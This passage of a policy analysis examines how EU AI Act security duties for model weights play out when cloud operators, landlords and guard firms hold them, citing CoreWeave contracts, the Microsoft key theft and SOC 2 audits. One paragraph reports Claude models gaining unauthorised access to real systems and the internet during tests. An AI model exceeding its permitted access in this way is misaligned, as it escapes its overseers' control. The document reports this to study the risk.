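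The Code calls for red-teaming that tests both network and physical access, but a model provider that tried to break into its cloud operator's data centre without permission would be committing a crime in most countries. Even with permission, the two companies would have to agree on what a good test looks like. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the work that AI security still needs. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming of AI systems and their supporting infrastructure ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendation. However, the ranking came from the outside experts, and independent reviewers checked specifically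 for bias.

Because the security work is divided, each company can detect only part of an attack. If a thief logs in with an Anthropic engineer's stolen password, the activity looks like ordinary customer use to the cloud operator. If the thief breaks in beneath the virtual machine, Anthropic's own monitoring may show nothing. Someone has to combine the two companies' evidence quickly. The Code calls for a security team to monitor alerts and respond promptly, but the model provider's team can do this for the lower layers only if the cloud operator forwards its alerts. The contract determines whether the operator must do so.

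### Work that falls between the companies

The table assigns every measure to somebody, but in practice parts of the work can be left to no one, or to people the model provider has never heard of.

Firmware, the built-in software of a server's chips, network cards and drives, is one example. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets the operator's staff restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. An attacker who tampers with either may be able to read what the server is processing without leaving a trace in the tenant's operating system.

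It makes sense for the cloud operator to maintain the firmware, because it knows its own hardware. But the Code's general security measures include regular software updates, and a signatory that rents a virtual machine can't choose the firmware version beneath it or see when somebody last changed it. The signatory can truthfully report that it patches everything it controls, but that doesn't include the firmware, where an attack would be hardest to notice.

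The same people who look after the firmware often look after the hardware. Parts fail constantly in a cluster of many thousands of chips, so technicians who replace drives have a legitimate reason to open the servers every day. The Code limits entry to "required personnel", but in a rented cluster the cloud operator decides who is required. When a drive fails, the tenant has to trust that someone wipes or destroys it.

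Some cloud operators have tried to design their systems so that this trust is unnecessary. In slides for a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) states that its Nitro System, the technology beneath its virtual machines, has eliminated operator access since 2017, and that an outside firm reviewed the system's security claims in 2023. If the design works as AWS describes it, AWS employees have no ordinary way to log in and look at a tenant's data. These claims don't cover the staff or machines of SpaceX, Oracle or CoreWeave, so a model provider that trains on several suppliers' infrastructure has to repeat the inquiry for each.

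Guards are easier to overlook than technicians. AWS lists staff training as a shared task, with AWS and the customer each training their own employees. A guard who works for an outside security firm is employed by neither. The list only gives examples, so AWS may well require training for these guards, but a customer cannot tell from the list alone.

Anthropic is further removed from the guards at a leased site than at a rented cluster. It may lease the site from a landlord, who pays another company to operate the building, which in turn hires a security firm. Three contracts then separate Anthropic from the guard at the gate. A spy seeking access to the weights might find it much easier to get that guard's job than one at Anthropic, where recruiters know the company is a target. However, Anthropic has a stronger case for insisting on its own guards around the servers than it would at a rented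 cluster, because no other tenants share the building.

The register of copies can be incomplete even when the model provider and the cloud operator both act in good faith. Cloud storage services usually keep several copies of each file on different drives, often in different buildings, so that a broken drive or a fire doesn't destroy the data, but the customer sees only one file. A model provider that uploads a checkpoint may therefore register one location while the weights are stored on many drives, and the cloud operator may move them whenever it rebalances its storage.

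The Code's demand for "all devices and locations" is more workable when read in light of its objective, accountability over every copy, because a literal reading would make it impossible to store weights in an ordinary cloud storage service. The model provider could record each storage area, its region and everyone who can read it, and get the cloud operator to explain how many copies it keeps and where it can store them. The provider should also encrypt the weights before uploading them. The extra copies are then useless without the key, and destroying every copy of the key makes them permanently unreadable, even on an old drive that was never wiped. Destroying the key arguably meets the Code's deletion condition, which matters to a tenant that has to leave at short notice.

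These measures don't help with copies of the weights that are in use. To serve a popular model, a company loads the weights into the memory of many servers at once. A register that lists only stored files would miss these copies, which are the most exposed to an attacker on a running machine.

### When the cloud operator runs the model

Shared responsibility divides security work between a cloud operator and its customer. In a cloud-run model service, the customer is the company that sends requests to the model, such as a bank or software firm. The model provider is a supplier, and the standard division gives it no tasks.

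Amazon Bedrock is the clearest case. AWS installs each provider's models in a dedicated "model deployment account" that the provider can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic likewise tells developers in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* that its staff "have no access to the inference infrastructure". Once Anthropic has handed over the weights, it cannot list the copies, watch for copying or look for intruders on the servers.

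AWS and Anthropic both present this separation as a benefit, and it does benefit customers. A hospital that sends patient records to Claude through Bedrock does not want Anthropic to read them, so AWS keeps Anthropic out of the account where the processing happens. But that account also holds the model's weights, so the same restriction prevents Anthropic from guarding its own model.

Whether AWS's own staff can reach the weights is harder to establish. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, published by AWS in December 2025, describes Mantle, the newer software that runs models on Bedrock. According to AWS, none of its employees can sign in to the underlying machines, because it has left out the usual tools for doing so. Every software update needs a valid signature before going live. The parts of Mantle that handle weights also produce attestation, a signed statement of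 what software is running.

These serious protections should shield weights in use from an ordinary AWS employee. But AWS makes its promise about customer data, such as prompts and answers, and mentions weights only in connection with attestation. It does not explain who can read the stored weights before Mantle loads them, who can approve a new version of the software, or whether Anthropic can check the attestation for itself. The stored weights are easier to steal than the weights in use because they are a complete set of files. *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*, a post on AWS's community site, places the base models in S3 storage in a separate AWS account, though its description of the design is partly guesswork.

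Encryption keys raise the same difficulty. According to AWS's documentation, customers who customise a model on Bedrock can encrypt their version with a key they manage. This protects the customised version, but it does not show that Anthropic holds the key to the original weights. Without that key, Anthropic cannot lock a copy it no longer trusts.

AWS has also taken over the monitoring of requests. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and its staff may review what the automatic filters flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS does not share this material with model providers. The first signs of someone probing the service for a way to reach the weights might therefore be in records that Anthropic can't see. AWS also manages Bedrock's rate limits, and limiting output is one of the Code's suggestions for slowing the theft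 of weights.

Anthropic also offers Claude through a service it operates itself, Claude Platform on AWS. Customers access and pay for it through their AWS accounts, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains. Requests may leave AWS for what AWS calls Anthropic's primary cloud. Anthropic keeps control of the software around its weights, and the arrangement resembles a rented cluster with AWS as the sales channel.

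This makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that it had no choice about losing access on Bedrock. It chose to sell through a service that AWS runs entirely, presumably because some customers insist on it. AWS recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data, or that need the service to be covered by AWS's audit reports, which do not cover Claude Platform on AWS. These organisations probably include governments and banks, and losing them as customers would be expensive. But the Commission could fairly ask why Anthropic considered the loss of access acceptable for a particular model, and customer demand is a commercial reason that does not address security.

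Microsoft's Foundry offers models under both kinds of arrangement in a single catalogue. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud and states that the models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. This suggests that OpenAI has little or no day-to-day view of those machines. Microsoft explains in detail how it handles prompts, including the approval its employees need before reviewing a flagged one, but it does not describe in comparable detail who can access the base weights.

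Claude works differently on Foundry, where Anthropic operates the service under both hosting options, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. One option runs on Microsoft's Azure machines and the other on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure, most of which it probably rents. Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are available only under the second option, while Opus 5.5 is available under both. Anthropic does not give security as the reason, but the example shows that a model provider can decide which clouds get a copy of each model, and this is about the most useful power it has.

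Google serves Claude, Mistral's models and xAI's Grok on a platform it now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud describes these as managed services that require no infrastructure from the customer. It promises not to share prompts and answers with third parties, but it does not say who can read the weights. One can conclude only that Google runs the serving machines and must have working copies of the weights on them. Google also competes with all three companies, so it matters who inside Google can open those files.

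Letting customers choose where their requests are processed adds to the number of places where the model's weights need protection. With Google's and Microsoft's global options, any region that supports the model may answer a request. Both companies also let customers keep processing within the EU for some models. A French company that picks the EU option keeps its data in Europe, but its choice doesn't remove the copies of the weights in America or Asia. The model provider needs to list every copy in its register, and only the cloud operator knows where they all are.

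The Code allows replacement measures, so Anthropic could leave some of the security work to AWS. It could rely on AWS's register of copies, provided it could consult the register and had some reason to think it accurate. It could also accept AWS's intrusion detection if AWS had to tell it promptly about any attack on the deployment account. But if each company assumed the other was monitoring the weights, only Anthropic would be legally accountable for the mistake.

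### The stolen key at Microsoft

Large cloud operators can be breached despite their strong security teams, though a model provider may reasonably believe that its weights are safer with one of them than in a building of its own. In the best-documented case, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into its Exchange Online email service in 2023. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, reported in its April 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that the hackers had reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

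The hackers got in with a stolen signing key. When a user logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a short signed file that proves the user's identity to the rest of the system. Anyone with the signing key can forge a token for another user. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software meant that business and government mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with it.

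The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and it called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic alarm for old keys still in use. It could not establish how the hackers had got the key. In September 2023 it had published a theory that the key leaked through a crash dump, a file of memory contents saved after a failure. The Code's rule on non-persistent memory is meant to prevent this sort of leak. Microsoft later found no crash dump that contained the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024.

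Customers could do very little to prevent the attack. They could not replace Microsoft's key or repair its software, and strong passwords and login codes did not help because a forged token skips the login. They had a better chance of detecting it. The State Department found the intrusion in June 2023 because it paid for a more expensive licence with detailed logs and its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. Many customers without those logs had no way to detect the intrusion. Customers could also have encrypted their most sensitive messages with a key that Microsoft did not hold, so that the hackers could not read them.

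The hackers were after email, and the Board did not report any theft of model weights. But cloud storage also relies on the operator's identity system to decide who may open a file, so a similar failure could expose weights. In a rented cluster, a model provider could encrypt its stored copies with keys kept outside that system and set its own alerts on access. It would still depend on the operator to explain a breach, and Microsoft's explanation was wrong for six months. A provider that had to report a breach to the AI Office might therefore pass on a wrong explanation. On Bedrock, the provider could not set its own alerts, because only AWS can monitor the account that holds the weights.

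## Passing security requirements down by contract

A cloud operator can take on duties to inspect its building for a model provider, warn the provider of a break-in and wipe the operator's drives by signing a contract that contains them. Article 55 does not impose these duties on the operator. Flow-down means passing a requirement to a supplier by contract and having the supplier pass it to its own suppliers. For example, a model provider that needs regular site inspections requires them in its contract with the cloud operator, which requires them in its contract with the building's owner.

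Flow-down is the main legal tool because the AI Act puts legal pressure only on the model provider. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Commission can demand documents and corrective measures from the provider and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that only rents out the machines risks none of this if someone steals the weights. A contract gives that company its own reason to prevent the theft, but the model provider has to enforce it and may hesitate to sue a company whose machines it needs.

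### Does the law require such a contract?

Neither Article 55 nor the Code's security measures require a model provider to have a security contract with its cloud operator. The closest provision is a recital in the Code (Samwald et al.), which says that cooperation on systemic risk may involve agreements to share information. The partners it names are licensees, companies that modify the model, and companies that build products on it. AWS might count as a licensee when it runs Claude on Bedrock, but probably not when it rents Anthropic a cluster.

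Some of the Code's commitments are still very hard to keep without a contract. A signatory must justify its security measures in the Model Report. It must also send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that weights were stolen, covering when the incident began, what led to it and what the company is doing about it. Much of this information belongs to the cloud operator, which can keep it private unless it has promised to share it.

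Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires written agreements with suppliers, but it applies to high-risk AI systems. These are AI products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, and they are a separate category from systemic-risk models. Under the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*), the provider of a high-risk system must have an agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

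The article can cover cloud hosting because hosting is a service. *Recital 88*, which explains the article and is reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists model training among the purposes that suppliers serve. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) also treats cloud companies that host other companies' models as suppliers under the article.

Under Article 25(4), the cloud company owes its help to the maker of the high-risk system. Suppose a software firm uses Claude on Bedrock to rank job applicants. AWS must agree with that firm on what help it will give, but the article does not require AWS to promise anything to Anthropic, whose model weights it holds. Schnurr finds the article "largely silent" on dealings further up the supply chain, which depend on each supplier's own contracts.

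Anthropic could rely on the article directly if it sold a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool. It might then argue that AWS must also help it comply with Article 55, because the text refers to "the obligations set out in this Regulation" without limiting them to the high-risk rules. Schnurr reads the duty more narrowly, as covering only what the provider needs for the high-risk system. That reading is more natural because the provision is in the high-risk chapter.

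Schnurr also recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract about the high-risk system, to keep high-risk rules from spreading across the whole market for digital services. Microsoft and other companies supported the research series, but the views are Schnurr's own. Even without Schnurr's proposed limit, the duty would not cover a cluster that Anthropic rents to train a general-purpose model.

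### What banks and data controllers must put in their contracts

The EU has prescribed contract terms for other companies that rely on someone else's computers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology risk at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Article 30 lists terms for every contract with a technology supplier and adds stricter ones when the service supports a "critical or important" function. Article 28 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), similarly sets terms for contracts between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

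The table compares the terms with the rules for systemic-risk models. "Critical" marks the DORA terms that apply only to critical or important functions.

| Subject | DORA, Article 30 | GDPR, Article 28 | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and content | One written document with a full description of the service and its service levels; precise performance targets (critical) | Written contract stating the purpose, duration and type of processing; the processor follows documented instructions | No counterpart |
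| Location | Countries or regions of service and storage, with advance notice of changes | Instructions extend to transfers outside the EU | The Code's register of locations binds the model provider alone |
| Security | Protection of data; appropriate security measures and tested contingency plans (critical) | All the security measures in Article 32 of the GDPR; confidentiality duties for staff | The model provider's own duty |
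| Subcontracting | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical functions, and on what conditions | Controller's written authorisation; same obligations for the subcontractor; processor fully liable for it | No counterpart |
| Audit | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the customer, its appointee and the regulator (critical) | Information and audits, including inspections, for the controller or its auditor | No counterpart |
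| Security testing | Supplier takes part in the customer's simulated attacks (critical) | No specific term | The Code calls for red-teaming but gives suppliers no duty to cooperate |
| Incidents | Help at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance; notice of developments that could seriously affect the service (critical) | Help with the controller's security and breach-reporting duties | The model provider reports to the AI Office; no supplier has to inform the model provider |
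| Regulators | Supplier cooperates fully with the customer's regulators | Help when the controller has to consult its regulator | No counterpart for suppliers |
| Training | Conditions for the supplier to join the customer's security training | No specific term | The Code calls for training on insider threats but does not mention suppliers |
| Exit | Termination rights, notice periods and return of data; a transition period (critical) | Deletion or return of all data, as the controller chooses | The Code's deletion condition binds the model provider alone |

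Article 28 of the GDPR also requires processors to help with requests from individuals, such as to erase their data, and to warn the controller if an instruction seems unlawful. The duty to help with individuals' requests has no obvious equivalent for model weights. A similar duty to warn could be useful to a model provider, because a cloud operator may notice an insecure set-up before its customer does.

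The GDPR comes closest to legally requiring suppliers to pass their obligations down to subcontractors. A processor that hires another processor must impose the same data protection obligations on it, and remains fully liable to the controller if the subcontractor fails to meet them. DORA places more of the duty on the customer. Under its Article 29, a bank must assess before signing whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would stop the bank or its regulator from monitoring the service. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that DORA also requires changes to the contracts between technology suppliers and their subcontractors.

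Although DORA's audit term uses the word "unrestricted", the supplier has a right to agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A model provider could expect the same objection at a shared data centre. Unlike a bank, which starts with a right to inspect and negotiates exceptions, a model provider also has to negotiate for the right itself.

Both laws can apply in a data centre that holds model weights and still do little to protect the weights. If a bank uses Claude on Bedrock for a critical function, its contract must let it inspect AWS's service. If the bank's requests contain customers' names, AWS must delete or return those names when the service ends. Neither law gives Anthropic equivalent rights over the copy of Claude that answers the requests, unless the weights themselves count as personal data.

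### One inspection, three contracts

The Code's measure on physical security includes "regular inspections" for unauthorised people or devices. Suppose a model provider rents servers from a cloud operator, the operator leases the building from a landlord, and the landlord hires a guard company. The requirement then has to pass through three contracts to reach the guards, and each contract changes it.

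In plain words, the contract between the model provider and the cloud operator could read:

> Each month, the operator will inspect every room that holds the customer's servers, without telling site staff the date in advance. It will check every person against the access list and every device against the equipment register, and report any mismatch to the customer within three days. The customer may attend an inspection or carry out its own.

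This clause is fairly strong, but the operator writes both of the lists used in the check. A dishonest technician can make a spying device look authorised by adding it to the equipment register. The model provider probably doesn't know the hardware well enough to notice, even if it attends the check.

The operator controls the server rooms but not the rest of the building, so it needs a promise from the landlord:

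> The landlord will inspect the entrances, loading bays, plant rooms and cable routes every month. It will report to the operator within three days any person without a valid pass and any equipment it cannot identify. It will admit the operator and the operator's customers for their own inspections.

"Unauthorised" means less in a shared building, because an engineer who works for another tenant has a valid pass and the landlord will let them walk past the model provider's cables. The landlord may also refuse to admit the operator's customers, because the other tenants have security rules too.

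The guard company's contract turns the inspection into a routine:

> On every shift, a guard will walk the marked route, check passes, and record anything out of place. The company will send the record to the landlord within three days.

A guard can recognise a stranger or a forced door, but is much less likely to spot a small recording device among thousands of network cables. If the landlord pays the guard's company for completed rounds, the company has more reason to finish a round than to investigate something odd. Training would help, but more people would then know where the weights are.

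Delays add up as incident reports pass back up the chain of contracts. If each contract allows three days, a guard's discovery could take nine days to reach the model provider. The provider could still meet the Code's five-day deadline, which starts only when it becomes aware of the incident, but the thief would have a nine-day start. A provider that agreed to such slow reporting would also find it hard to show that it had followed the Code, which calls for processes that capture relevant information before an incident occurs.

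Enforcement is weak for a similar reason. Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue for breach. If the guards skip their rounds, the model provider has a claim against the cloud operator, which has a claim against the landlord, which has a claim against the guard company. Each claim may be capped separately, and a local guard company could not cover the loss of a stolen frontier model.

The model provider can avoid some of these problems by shortening the chain. It could inspect the server rooms itself, have the guards report suspicious finds to it immediately, and sign a short agreement directly with the landlord. This is easiest when the provider is the only tenant at a leased site and asks for these terms before signing the lease.

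### What OpenAI and Meta agreed with CoreWeave

Most hosting contracts are secret, but CoreWeave, a cloud operator that specialises in AI, has filed two of its customer agreements with the US securities regulator. The *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers "bare metal" servers, so OpenAI rents whole physical machines. The *Master Services Agreement* with Meta covers a wider range of cloud services. CoreWeave removed some deadlines and sums of money from the public versions, but the remaining text shows what terms large AI companies have been able to obtain.

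The Meta agreement has a true flow-down clause. CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval for any subcontractor and must ensure that each one expressly accepts all of CoreWeave's applicable obligations. OpenAI's approval right covers only subcontractors for a "Core Aspect" of the service and excludes CoreWeave's affiliates. But CoreWeave promises OpenAI that its subcontractors will comply with the security standards, and it is liable for their actions as if they were its own. A model provider would want both the flow-down clause and the liability for subcontractors, which is roughly what the GDPR requires for personal data.

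Neither clause clearly covers a landlord or a guard company. Both agreements mention "subcontractors" and "suppliers" separately elsewhere, so CoreWeave could argue that a landlord is only a supplier. A model provider could prevent that argument by naming landlords and guard companies in the clause.

The published text of the OpenAI agreement also does not name the data centres or limit them to certain countries, although the separate order forms may do so. Anthropic rents from CoreWeave too, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that those data centres are in the United States. For a bank, DORA would require the contract to state the location. A model provider needs the same information for its register of copies, and a right to object before the operator moves anything.

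#### Security standards and audits

CoreWeave promises OpenAI security at least as strict as what it uses for its own data and no weaker than industry standards for similar cloud services. The Code may demand more, because a data centre's security can match its competitors' and still be too weak for a particular model.

The agreement treats a request from OpenAI for stricter security as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave must provide the feature unless doing so is technologically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a profit margin. The two companies must still agree on an order form. This suits the Code's approach fairly well, because OpenAI can buy more protection as its models become more capable. Meta's position is weaker, because CoreWeave "may choose" whether to provide a feature that Meta requests.

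OpenAI also has a right to test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, including by trying to get past their security. This gives OpenAI some of the permission it needs for the Code's red-teaming, though the clause does not mention physical break-ins. The main agreement does not give OpenAI a general right to inspect the data centres, but OpenAI can ask for information about the security standards. Those standards are in an exhibit that CoreWeave left out of the public filing, and the exhibit may contain inspection rights.

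OpenAI must hand over its test results, most of which become CoreWeave's confidential information. This could limit what OpenAI tells the AI Office. The Code asks signatories to include independent security reviews in their Model Reports only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. The agreement does permit disclosures that a law or a competent authority requires, normally after notice to CoreWeave. A formal demand from the Commission would probably qualify, but a voluntary report under the Code might not. A model provider could remove the doubt with one sentence in the contract allowing disclosure to the AI Office.

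#### Notice of a break-in

CoreWeave must notify OpenAI of a security incident "without undue delay", within a period that CoreWeave redacted from the public filing. It must also preserve records and cooperate with OpenAI's investigation. The filing does disclose that OpenAI has at most 72 hours to warn CoreWeave about incidents that affect CoreWeave.

The definition of an incident is as important as the deadline. Under the OpenAI agreement, any unauthorised access to a subcontractor's facility associated with OpenAI's confidential information is an incident, even if nobody can show that the intruder took anything. At CoreWeave's own facilities, an incident occurs only if the information itself is lost, disclosed or accessed. CoreWeave might therefore not have to report an intruder in its server room if it believes the intruder obtained no information. A model provider would be safer with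 the wider definition for every building.

CoreWeave's agreement with Meta bars CoreWeave from telling regulators about an incident without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires disclosure. The clause is understandable, because a customer wants to control what others say about a breach of its data. But the AI Act does not require CoreWeave to report a theft of weights, so the AI Office might hear about one only from Meta.

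#### Liability

Cloud operators rarely accept unlimited liability for a customer's losses. Both agreements set one limit for most claims and another for security failures. CoreWeave removed the amounts from the filings.

The OpenAI agreement leaves open to dispute whether any liability limit applies to stolen weights. Claims for breach of confidentiality are exempt from the general limit, while claims for breach of the security standards have their own limit. If a thief copied OpenAI's weights because CoreWeave had left a door unguarded, OpenAI would call it a breach of confidentiality and CoreWeave a breach of the security standards. The Meta agreement settles the point in CoreWeave's favour by stating that a breach of the security section is not a breach of confidentiality.

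OpenAI might also struggle to recover an AI Act fine. The agreement counts fines owed to "a state or federal governmental agency" as direct damages, which are easier to claim than indirect losses. Those words fit American authorities much better than the European Commission.

Even full compensation would not undo the theft, and it would go to OpenAI, not to the people a stolen model could harm, who may have no connection with either company. Liability is useful mainly because it gives the operator a financial reason to spend more on security beforehand. A low limit on liability weakens that reason.

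### Deleting the weights when the contract ends

The Code's security commitment covers unpublished weights until every copy on the operator's drives has been "securely deleted", even if the hosting contract ends first. After the contract ends, the provider may no longer have access to the machines and may have less influence over their owner.

CoreWeave promises OpenAI a "zero retention policy", with the details in the unpublished security standards. If CoreWeave ends the agreement because of a breach by OpenAI, it must also remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information from the servers before it sells them or configures them for someone else. The published text does not require a certificate of deletion or describe what happens to drives that failed earlier.

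Meta has to ask for deletion when its agreement or account ends. CoreWeave then has a recovery period, whose length is not public, before it must delete the data "as soon as reasonably practicable". Recovery periods protect ordinary customers who close an account by mistake, but they leave a model provider's weights on machines that the provider no longer uses and perhaps no longer monitors.

Security terms should therefore continue until the last copy is gone. The OpenAI agreement lists clauses that remain in force after it ends, including confidentiality and zero retention, but the list leaves out CoreWeave's security standards and its duty to report incidents. The list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI could argue that the omitted clauses continue by their nature, but listing them would be better.

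Both deletion promises are also subject to applicable law. If an American court orders CoreWeave to preserve data as evidence, CoreWeave may have to keep a copy that OpenAI wants it to destroy. OpenAI's commitment under the Code would last as long as that copy existed.

A better exit clause would require the operator to identify every remaining copy, including those on backup systems and failed drives, and erase or destroy each one by a fixed date. The operator would then sign a certificate listing the drives by serial number, and its security duties would end only when the model provider accepted the certificate. In a cloud-run model service, the operator would also have to destroy any encryption keys it holds.

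A model provider may have little time to move out when a contract ends. The SpaceX agreements that Willison quotes, for example, require only 90 days' notice. Moving the weights would be easy, because a model file is tiny compared with a data centre's storage, but finding replacement chips could take much longer. Anthropic would be tempted to keep its models on the old machines until the last day, leaving little time to check that they had been deleted. DORA avoids some of this pressure for banks by requiring an adequate transition period for critical services. OpenAI negotiated a transition period with CoreWeave, though its length is not public.

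### Can large AI companies get better terms?

One could object that OpenAI and Anthropic spend enough to demand whatever contract terms they want, without help from a law. The CoreWeave agreements partly support this. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only for listed reasons, such as a legal order, agreed maintenance or unpaid bills. It must also provide most features that OpenAI is willing to pay for, and OpenAI may attack CoreWeave's systems as a test. A customer who rents a few servers is unlikely to get any of these terms.

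But size did not guarantee strong terms. Meta is also an enormous company, and its terms are weaker than OpenAI's on several points. CoreWeave can suspend Meta's service at its sole discretion for emergency maintenance or to protect its network, and can access Meta's information to investigate security risks. Meta owns a great deal of computing power, so it may have cared less about these terms than OpenAI did.

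A counterargument is that computing capacity is scarce, so a company that urgently needs chips cannot be demanding about security. Anthropic's recent spending suggests this urgency. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, and suggests that the company may be feeling a "compute pinch". According to Verdict, rapid growth in revenue and use led Anthropic to speed up its search for infrastructure, which resulted in a deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1 and its more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. If a dispute over security ended that deal, Anthropic would have to replace that capacity while its competitors were also looking for chips.

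Suppliers also have alternatives. When CoreWeave announced its agreement with Anthropic, it said that nine of the ten leading AI model providers now used its platform. If one of them insists on an expensive security measure, CoreWeave may be able to rent the machines to another. But if most of its largest customers asked for similar terms, such as an inspection clause, CoreWeave would find it harder to refuse, and one audit team could serve them all.

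Anthropic has spread its work across suppliers, training and running Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. This should make it easier to move work away from an operator with poor security. It helps less when every supplier's machines are already full. Each new supplier also adds another contract, set of subcontractors and place from which to delete the weights.

A shortage of chips probably weakens the enforcement of a contract more than its wording. A monthly inspection costs almost nothing compared with the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX, so SpaceX has little financial reason to refuse one, though it has much more reason to resist unlimited liability. Enforcement becomes difficult if SpaceX later stops carrying out the inspections. Anthropic can complain or sue, but its strongest response is to leave, and a company short of chips may put that off for months.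 The threat still has some force because SpaceX would lose the income.

A smaller model provider has the same duty under Article 55 but much less business to offer a cloud operator. Prescribed contract terms would help it most, because they would not depend on how much it spends. A bank can tell an operator that it is not allowed to sign without an audit clause, and the operator knows that every other bank must ask for the same clause. A model provider can say only that it needs an adequate level of protection, and the operator can reply that its standard terms already provide one.

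## Evidence about a data centre the model provider does not run

A cloud operator that argues its standard terms are adequate usually has an audit report to support the claim. The model provider then has to decide how much the report proves about the security of a data centre that the provider may not be allowed to enter.

### From promises to break-ins

The easiest evidence to obtain is the cloud operator's own statement, such as AWS's claim that its staff cannot access customers' data on its Nitro System. Even if such a statement is detailed and true, customers cannot verify it from the text alone, though the operator may be sued if it is false.

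Even an honest supplier can be wrong about its own set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Nobody stole any weights, and the environment was not a rented data centre. However, a model provider runs the same kind of risk when it relies on a host's description of its own machines.

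A certificate adds an outsider's judgement. The best known is for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks the operator's procedures against the standard and repeats the checks regularly. Customers normally see the certificate and its scope but not the test results. They can tell that the operator has an organised way of managing security, but not whether, for example, guards checked every pass over a given period.

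An independent auditor's report contains much more. The usual format is SOC 2, from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers whether the security measures, which auditors call controls, were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often a year. For example, the auditor might pick 25 people who received door passes during the year and check that someone approved each pass.

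A site inspection lets customers check whatever concerns them most. In a pooled inspection, several customers send one team and share its findings. This is cheaper and less disruptive, but the team will concentrate on the concerns the customers share. A model provider that sends its own people can ask who is able to reach the racks that hold its weights. Staff usually know when either kind of inspection will happen, so an inspection is better evidence of a building's layout than of how staff routinely behave. An auditor who samples a year of door records may catch lapses that an inspector would miss.

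Red-teaming that includes the building is the best test of whether the protections work together, because someone tries to get in. A successful break-in proves that there is a weakness, but real attackers may still get in where the team failed, because they can have more time and fewer rules. A foreign intelligence service, for example, could spend a year getting one of its people hired.

A chip's attestation of its software can't replace any of these kinds of evidence because it doesn't cover physical security, such as guards and doors.

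### A real audit report

SOC 2 reports are normally confidential, but Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* on 18 of its data centres in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt is publicly available. It is a Type 2 report covering all of 2023. The auditor, Schellman, gave a clean opinion, meaning that it found the controls well designed and effective "in all material respects".

The report covers suites or cabinets, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. It leaves out several network services, including the cables that connect one customer's equipment to another's. Those cables could offer a way to reach a model provider's weights. The report also excludes joint ventures unless it states otherwise, so a tenant in a jointly owned building would have to check that its site is covered.

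Schellman tested whether Digital Realty had kept its own commitments to customers. One of them is to maintain "commercially reasonable industry standards for physical security". That is a sensible promise for ordinary business computers, but it may fall short of a model provider's Security Goal, as may CoreWeave's similar promise to OpenAI.

A clean opinion also doesn't mean that every test passed. The report includes management's responses to "testing exceptions", so the auditor apparently found some failures but did not consider them serious enough to change its opinion. A failure that is minor for most customers, such as cancelling a former contractor's pass late, could be serious for a company with something worth stealing.

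The evidence was also fairly old by the time customers could read it. Schellman signed the opinion on 19 March 2024, more than 14 months after the period began. A customer who relied on it until a similar report for 2024 came out would have been using some test results over two years old.

### How a supplier drops out of a SOC 2 report

Companies that get SOC 2 reports often depend on suppliers, which auditors call subservice organisations. If a model provider commissioned a SOC 2 report on its own service, for example, its cloud operator would be a subservice organisation. According to the AICPA (2022), the company's management may choose between two ways of treating such a supplier.

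Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test the supplier's controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the company must still describe what the supplier does and the types of controls it expects the supplier to have (complementary subservice organisation controls). The company also describes how it monitors the supplier. In practice, this monitoring can consist of reading the supplier's SOC 2 report once a year.

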